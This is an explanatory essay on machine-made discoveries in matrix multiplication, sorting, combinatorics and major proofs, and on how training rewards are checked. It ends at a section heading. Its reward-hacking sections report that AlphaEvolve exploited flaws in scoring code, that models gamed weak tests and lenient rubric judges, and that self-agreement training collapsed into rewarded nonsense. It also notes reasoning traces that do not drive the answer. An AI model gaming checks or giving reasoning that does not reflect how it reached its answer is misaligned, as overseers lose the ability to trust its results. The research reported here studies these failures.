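A result shows that a machine found a method people lacked only if nobody had it before, someone has verified it, and it beats the best human method. For an open problem, any solution meets the last condition.

The first test is easy to fail by accident. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

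Even when a result passes all three tests, people may have contributed more to it than the machine did. So it also matters what the system learned by imitation, what it found by search or reward, and what people gave it.

### Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 4 by 4 matrices by the school method, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second, which takes four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the answer, or 64 in all. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices this way takes eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), his seven products are

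m₁ = (a + d)(e + h), m₂ = (c + d)e, m₃ = a(f − h), m₄ = d(g − e), m₅ = (a + b)h, m₆ = (c − a)(e + f), m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, the top right entry should be af + bh, and m₃ + m₅ gives af − ah + ah + bh, in which the ah terms cancel.

Strassen's formulas never swap the order of a multiplication, so they also work when a, b and the rest are matrices. You can therefore cut each 4 by 4 matrix into four 2 by 2 blocks and do seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that takes 48 for plain numbers, and two years later Abraham Waksman reduced that to 46. But both methods rely on xy being equal to yx, which is not generally true for matrices, so they don't work on blocks. For methods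 that do work on blocks, and so speed up the multiplication of large matrices, 49 was the record for more than 50 years.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues described in *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), turned the search for a better method into a single-player game. For 4 × 4 matrices, the board is a 16 × 16 × 16 array, with a 1 for each of the 64 products in the school method and a 0 everywhere else. Each multiplication in an algorithm takes a combination of entries from the first matrix, multiplies it by a combination from the second, and adds the result to certain entries of the answer. Three lists of 16 numbers describe these choices and together define a pattern over the array. Each move subtracts one such pattern and lowers the score by one point. The game ends when every cell is 0, so a 47-move game gives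 an algorithm with 47 multiplications.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor used whole numbers from −2 to 2 in its lists, which allows more than 10³³ different moves. It learned by trial and error, using a search like AlphaZero's, and by imitating demonstrations. Software generated these by adding up random patterns to make a board, so each board came with a sequence of moves that would clear it. The demonstrations included no human algorithms. People supplied the rules, including the idea of treating multiplication as an array, which mathematicians had used for decades.

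AlphaTensor found an algorithm that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Some terms cancel there that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. Anyone can check the result by adding up the 47 patterns and comparing all 4,096 cells. AlphaTensor also lowered the record for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer modified its algorithm to use only 95.

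The next advance came from DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Language models edit a program, software scores each edited version, and the best ones become starting points for further edits. For matrix multiplication, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for algorithms by starting with random patterns and gradually adjusting them until they add up to the array. After 15 successive edits, the improved program found an algorithm that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The algorithm works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, and can handle blocks.

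That would not have helped anyone multiply ordinary matrices, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this obstacle with a change of coordinates that turned all the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's algorithm into fractions, so it works for any numbers that can be halved.

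Small savings add up, since a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be divided into 4 by 4 blocks six times over.

| Method | Multiplications for 4 by 4 | Works for | Multiplications for 4,096 by 4,096, relative to Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | all numbers | 496% |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | all numbers | 100% |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 | 78% |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | complex numbers | 88% |
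| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | numbers that can be halved | 88% |

AlphaEvolve's algorithm passes all three tests for matrices of this size, but it is not the best method for every size. With 48 multiplications, the work for an n by n matrix grows roughly as n to the power 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen. Theorists have proved that an exponent of about 2.37 is possible, but the methods that achieve it save work only on matrices far too large to use.

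### Sorting, and a rule for learning

AlphaDev, another relative of AlphaZero, searched for faster ways to sort short lists. In *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had it build programs one processor instruction at a time, with no human programs to copy, and rewarded it for correct sorting and speed. Its program for sorting three items took 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark.

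The saved instruction was unnecessary because one common procedure puts two of the items, B and C, in order before it finds the smallest of A, B and C. Since B is already no larger than C, comparing A with B is enough. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library, where the routines made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. That summer the programmer Cassio Neri published even shorter and faster code for three items. People had evidently not tried very hard to improve the benchmark that AlphaDev beat.

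Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general method in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. People had designed the rules that reinforcement learning programs use to update themselves, including the temporal-difference method behind TD-Gammon. The researchers replaced the rule with a second network, which took an agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and produced the targets towards which the agent should adjust. Many agents learned to play games under this rule, and the researchers adjusted the second network to make them learn better.

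The resulting rule beat all existing ones on Atari games, a standard benchmark. It also outperformed several leading methods on games that were not used to discover it, so it had not simply adapted to Atari. Nobody supplied demonstrations, but people chose the games and decided that every agent should estimate the value of its actions. The rule is a network rather than a short formula, which makes it easy to run but hard to explain.

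### Language models that write programs for a scorer

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game designed for one problem. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of code, it can propose sensible programs for many problems, which a scorer can then evaluate. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried this with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*.

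FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, and three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The most cards you can lay out without forming a set is 20. Mathematicians ask the same question for cards with more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

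People wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. It produced about a million versions, and the loop kept returning the better ones to it to improve on. The model had learned to write plausible code by imitation, but its training data didn't contain the answer, and it could not have identified the answer without the scorer.

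FunSearch outputs programs, which people can read. The researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs for a related problem. They restricted the search to that kind of symmetry and found larger solutions, which improved a general lower bound on how fast cap sets grow.

AlphaEvolve extended the approach to longer programs and more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. Novikov and colleagues found that results got worse if every edit started from the original program instead of an improved one, or if the system used only a smaller language model. Both the selection of improved programs and what the model had learned by imitation therefore contributed to the results.

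Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve usually recovered the best known answer and sometimes improved it. It was also very good at finding flaws in the scoring code, such as an overly generous tolerance for approximate solutions, so a record found this way has to be checked by a method the search could not exploit.

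### From contest proofs to open problems

AlphaEvolve's problems can be scored numerically, since a set with 512 cards is better than one with 496, but a proof is either complete or not. AlphaProof, which started from human proofs, gets its reward from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), software first translated a large collection of problems into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. When AlphaProof faced a hard problem, it also generated millions of variants and trained on them.

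At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. It took up to three days, well over the time allowed, and people translated the problems into Lean. These results fail the first test, because the people who set an olympiad problem already have a solution.

In May 2026, a general reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He also thought that no human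 should get credit for the solution itself. These views are compatible because a new proof can consist of existing theorems that nobody had thought to combine.

On 10 August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised a known mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The bound concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. Claude drew on earlier human research, and Anthropic presented the result as an example of a model taking mathematicians' ideas further.

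### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that such a singularity can form.

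Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had done much of the work. They had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations, driven by a smooth external force. Combining all the layers produces the singularity, but it can also make the total force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI groups appear to have completed the remaining step, which was to build a similar sequence while keeping the total force smooth.

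OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the search. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and encouraged them to try varied approaches. After a group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that found the proof, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

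This is variation, evaluation and selective retention on a large scale, and people do part of the selecting. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its skill came from outcome rewards. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where mathematicians had published their earlier work.

The agents had another advantage, because OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Knowing that a solution exists makes a long search easier to justify. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had used AI models to solve related problems but had not solved Navier–Stokes. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said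 the company's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while its proof about frictionless fluids used a different one.

The result settled a problem that people had failed to solve. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but they haven't learned much from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks a thorough rewrite could make it useful. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In his view, the machines finished a new method that people had invented.

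OpenAI's proof also concerns a fluid driven by an external force. The prize rules allow this, but the case with no external force remained open. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a singularity in that case too. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* covered the paper, they had not released the certificate and nobody outside the team had checked the claim, so it doesn't yet pass the second test.

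### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from the model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the resulting 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A typical result took about as much computation as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

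A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and it revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, which a computer has checked. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company published about half the results without full verification. Many of the claims therefore still need a human reader.

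Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but experts still have to check that this is the intended statement and that no one had proved it before. With hundreds of manuscripts, that takes a lot of time. The need for these checks also makes it hard to estimate how often the model succeeds. OpenAI published less than one family of results for every ten problems, but it included only what it considered significant, and one family may contain several proofs of the same thing.

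Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. This makes them better evidence of what the model can do by itself than the Navier–Stokes proof, for which staff redirected the agents several times. The exceptions include a proof that the zeta function is never zero at points whose real part is above 7/8. An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing power. OpenAI published computing estimates and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but not the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the prompts contained.

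### The Riemann hypothesis

The result about 7/8 was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly one half. If so, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. A correct proof would also establish OpenAI's weaker result by another route.

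He published no conventional proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Separate tools confirmed that the statement matched the library's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the steps. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, and confirmed it (Datta, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, 2026).

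In his note, Alpöge traces the argument to one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the problem. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. One constructs a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution, and zero M times over at each. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so the number of solutions N must satisfy

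N × M ≤ D

and a high M gives a tight limit. To show that a polynomial is zero several times over at a point, one differentiates it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

To find a substitute, Alpöge looked in the real problem for a situation like a simplified one where he had seen two different ideas work together. There he used theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain serves as one extra repetition of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. He also admits that he has little command of some of the mathematics Claude used, and that his summary of those parts might make no sense.

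By this account, people supplied Stepanov's method and the plan for adapting it, while Claude supplied the length of the chain and much of the technical work. Quanta Magazine comments that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. But the account comes from a participant who works for the company that makes Claude, and experts can't yet compare the account with the proof. One expert told Quanta that the note reads as if "written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

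There may also be a human proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the draft is incomplete, and it has gaps. If he can fill them, people will have had a way to prove the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time as the machine, though Claude's would still be the first verified proof. By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the institute's president told the BBC the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

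### Who found it?

Alpöge openly describes what he and Claude each contributed, but often the people involved disagree about who did what. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a Copenhagen research group had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

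Searching published papers can't settle that kind of dispute, because a scientist may have told the model about an unpublished finding. Claude may only have developed a central idea that the group gave it, or it may have contributed more by working out what the group's raw observations meant. To find out, an outsider would need the group's unpublished notes and a record of what the group told Claude and when.

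The same question came up over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's models for his own research, and his statement appeared to suggest that the company's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that anyone saw the work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule it out. If that happened, part of what looked like discovery would have been imitation, and even OpenAI might be unable to trace it.

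Comparisons between separate human and machine efforts also have problems. In August 2026, Anthropic compared methods found by automated researchers with ideas from 28 human researchers, and it warned against treating this as a direct contest. In a fair contest, both sides would have similar time, computing power and chances to test their ideas. A system that tries hundreds of methods and reports the best has an advantage over a person who proposes a single idea, even if the person's first guess is usually better than the system's.

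### Answers to old questions, and new questions

Nearly all these systems worked on questions that people had posed. People chose the size of the matrices, the rules for cap sets and the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's evaluation, and they had been asking about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis for generations. Mathematicians also value good questions and useful definitions, and there is much less evidence that machines produce those.

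One example comes from knot theory. In *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a number called a knot's signature from measurements of the knot's geometry. It did so far better than chance, which suggested a connection between the geometry and the signature that nobody had noticed. The mathematicians checked which measurements affected the predictions most and used them to define a new quantity, the natural slope. They then conjectured how it was related to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected version. The network had learned by imitating calculated values rather than human opinions.

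The learned rule for reinforcement learning came closer to forming concepts without help. Oh and colleagues let each agent make some predictions with no assigned meaning, and the rule determined what the agent should predict. The predicted values often rose before important events, such as a large reward or a change in the agent's behavior, and they contained information that the standard predictions lacked. AlphaZero's chess ideas, which four grandmasters partly learned from examples, are similar in that the machine had a useful distinction and people had to work out what it was.

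Claude's August result on the zeta function improved a bound that mathematicians already knew. Someone had asked Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, so it answered a different question from the one it was given, but that question wasn't new. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stresses that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

The Riemann proof may contain better evidence. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that people value the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. If that expectation is right, Alpöge's code contains one or the other, and the chain of theta lifts is an obvious candidate. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify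 it greatly, and a short version would let them see which of its ideas can solve other problems.

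## What happens where results cannot be checked?

If Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could certify it before any mathematician understood it. No comparable check exists for a legal argument or an economic policy. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, training on verifiable rewards fails for "the vast majority of real-world tasks" because no program can tell whether the results are correct. The case for discovery depends on having a verifier, so it is weakest for these tasks.

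### From proofs to long-term plans

Checks vary widely in what they cost and what they miss.

| Task | Usual check | Cost of one check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Often seconds of computing | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Problem with a numerical answer | Answer key | Almost nothing, once someone has the answer | Wrong reasoning, errors in the key |
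| Program | Test suite | Seconds to minutes of computing | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Scientific hypothesis | Experiment | Days to years, plus materials | Chance results, faulty measurements |
| Legal argument | Expert opinion or a court's ruling | Hours to years | A flaw that persuades the judge |
| Long-term plan | Carrying it out | Years, often with only one attempt | What another plan would have achieved |

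Developers can sometimes find an easier way to check results. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the example of integrals. Finding one can be very hard, but software can test a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points. They also describe a project that turned web questions about law, physics and social science into multiple-choice questions, which software can mark. But this changes the task, because choosing the best of four conclusions about a contract takes less skill than writing the argument for one.

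### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

When no program can check a result, developers often ask people to rate it. Silver and Sutton object that the rater usually judges a proposal before seeing its consequences. They argue that this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a model can't learn a better strategy if the rater doesn't appreciate it.

When backgammon experts still favoured slotting, an expert rater would probably have marked down TD-Gammon's preferred opening move. The program could learn that move because its reward came from winning games.

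Silver and Sutton propose instead rewarding systems according to the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from the measured strength of the materials it designs. People can still supply the measurement by reporting a result they experienced, such as whether a cake was tasty, rather than predicting it from the recipe as an expert might.

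Measuring consequences can require a lot of data, though. Suppose one treatment works 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one works 80%. A trial needs about 80 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A health assistant with thousands of users could collect that much evidence quickly, but a climate policy can't be tested this way because there is only one planet to try it on.

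A measurement can also be a poor substitute for the goal. For example, beta blockers lower resting heart rate without making a person fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward by reporting how satisfied they are. This brings human judgement back, but users judge after experiencing the results. Their feedback works less well for harms they don't notice, such as a diet that slowly damages their kidneys.

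#### Recognising work that you couldn't produce

A rater may also recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Someone who would never have found a proof can sometimes follow it line by line. Researchers call this difference between producing work and checking it the generation-verification gap. Where it exists, human raters limit a model to work they can recognise as good, which may be far better than their own.

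But recognising rare good work requires a very low rate of false approvals. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that are good, t the chance that the rater approves a good attempt, and f the chance that the rater approves a bad one. The share of approved attempts that are good is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one attempt in a hundred is good and the rater approves 90% of the good ones. If the rater also approves 10% of the bad ones, only 8% of the approved attempts are good. That share rises to 48% if the rater approves 1% of the bad attempts, and to 90% if the rater approves 0.1%.

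Raters can reach such low error rates when they can break the work into steps and check each one, as with a proof or a calculation. Silver and Sutton's ceiling is more likely to apply when the rater has to predict consequences, as with a business strategy or a choice of experiment. Many tasks require both checking and prediction. A lawyer can confirm that a brief describes earlier cases accurately but may misjudge whether a new argument will persuade the court. Silver and Sutton argue from principle and report no experiments with raters, so how low the ceiling is in practice is still unknown.

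### Written criteria and model judges

Human raters are too slow to mark millions of attempts, so developers often use a language model as the judge. To make its marks more consistent, they give it a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each question. The reward is

(weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

For a question about headaches, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely causes, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding a dangerous dose. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends a dangerous dose still earns 8 of the 10 points.

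Rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to questions without an answer key. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that open-ended questions led to vague criteria. Narrowing the questions alone introduced made-up references that no model could verify, so every answer failed and gave no training signal. They designed the questions and criteria together and kept only the pairs a model could learn from. Their model trained only on instruction-following data, yet it improved by an average of 6.3 points on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning.

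#### How training exploits a flawed check

A model that learns from a reward also learns from errors in that reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a higher reward without doing the intended task better. Suppose a program must add up the primes below n, but the tests try only n = 10, 20 and 30. A program that looks up the answers 17, 77 and 129 in a table passes every test and earns the same reward as a real solution, but it fails at n = 40. DeepSeek measured reward hacking in an experiment with a judge of helpfulness, where the reward rose while scores on programming contests fell.

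Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this process with rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with answers scored by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). During training, a panel of three leading models graded the same answers on the same criteria. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last evaluation and measured what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

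| Judge and subject | Judge's wrong credits before training, as a share of all its decisions | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 20% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 5% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 6% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that looks fairly accurate on ordinary answers can therefore be much less reliable on the improvements that training produces. With the weak medical judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising.

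The judges' common mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treating an implied claim as stated, and accepting a statement on the right topic that didn't make the specific point required. The stronger judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers about 1 point more complete on a seven-point scale, but 2.9 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

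Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add material because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including particular content and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. They have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline, and they ran each main experiment only once. The panel was also made up of language models, though it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

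### Agreement among a model's own answers

Developers can also reward a model for agreeing with itself, without an outside judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it reached the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers used three sets of training problems and tested the models on other competition problems.

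At first, the models improved about as fast as models trained with an answer key, and their peak scores were roughly twice the base model's. When trained on two of the training sets, they matched the peak scores of models trained with an answer key. On the hardest set, about 17,000 problems, their scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while models trained with the answer key kept improving gradually.

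The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned a high reward because the reward was based on agreement among 32 answers.

#### Why the vote stops helping

Even without such a trick, rewarding agreement makes whichever answer is already most common more likely. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift from a reference model still applies, but p is now the probability of the majority answer instead of the right one. Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β).

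Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. If β is 1 and each round reaches the best trade-off, the probabilities change as follows.

| Round | Common wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

This is much like lowering the sampling temperature, except that training makes the change permanent.

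He et al. proved that, if the majority answer stays the same and training keeps raising its probability, the model eventually gives only that answer. They also compared five kinds of self-generated reward on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including agreement and several measures of confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

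The methods failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer favoured short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty encouraged repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened its initial preference, right or wrong. In another experiment, though, training on problems where it mostly favoured wrong answers led it to solve two unseen problems it had got wrong before. Greater confidence can therefore help on one problem and hurt on another.

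*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies how training on one problem affects others and links collapse to a direction of change that the problems share. Removing this direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. Collapse was also worse with larger training sets, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small sets were safer.

#### What delays the collapse

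Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid collapse. They could stop training when performance peaked, by testing the model on a set of problems with known answers equal to 1% of the training set. They could also use the original model's majority answers as targets throughout training, so that the model couldn't change its own targets. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also worked, and they could identify those problems from how often the model's answers agreed alone.

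Each remedy limits how far the method can go alone. Stopping at the right time requires some reliable answers, fixed targets preserve the original model's mistakes, and easy problems least need an answer key. Self-agreement can bring out abilities a model already has, but it can't identify a right answer that the model rarely reaches.

#### Rewarding the shape of reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignored the answer altogether and rewarded the structure of the reasoning trace. Software groups sentences that seem to do similar work, such as planning, calculating or checking, and connects two groups whenever one sentence follows another. The reward is

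C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of steps between groups. Three groups that are all connected score 1, while four in a single line score only 0.375.

On four mathematics tests, this reward raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 64.5% to 72.2%. An answer key raised it to 71.7% and majority voting to 71.1%. These differences are too small to show that structure is a better reward than correctness. But the structure reward did about as well as an answer key even though it contained no information about correctness, which suggests that much of the improvement came from drawing out abilities the model already had, as in the random-reward experiments.

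The method also works on open-ended tasks, where there is no common answer to vote for. Wang and colleagues report a 30% relative gain on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, after training with GRPO. But a language model scores the answers on WildBench, so this result still depends on a judge.

### Right answers with invalid or unused reasoning

Checking an answer against a key does not show whether the reasoning led to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether outcome rewards improve a model's reasoning as well as its answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning traces.

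Researchers tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the reasoning trace short at different points and making the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer was the same after an early cut as after the full trace, the rest of the trace had made little difference. They tested whether the trace was informative by removing the answer and giving the trace to a second model, both with and without the original question. A complete trace should lead that model to the same answer either way.

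Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. This version did about 5 percentage points better than the one that wrote out its reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended up low, but 18 points worse on tasks where at least one had stayed high.

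These results show a limit to Wen and colleagues' proof that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning. If the model's answer is fixed before it reasons, sound and unsound reasoning are followed by correct answers equally often, so the reward does not favour either on average.

A few demonstrations helped considerably. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures were close to zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before applying outcome rewards. They removed the final answers from the explanations so that the model learned how to approach the tasks. With 64 explanations, the second model could reach a consistent answer from about 65% of the traces, up from less than 10%. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without demonstrations but reached between 50% and 63% with larger sets.

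Adding rewards for the two measures also made the reasoning more useful and informative without demonstrations, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could almost never solve, because they contain no information about how to solve such tasks.

#### Imitation doesn't guarantee valid reasoning either

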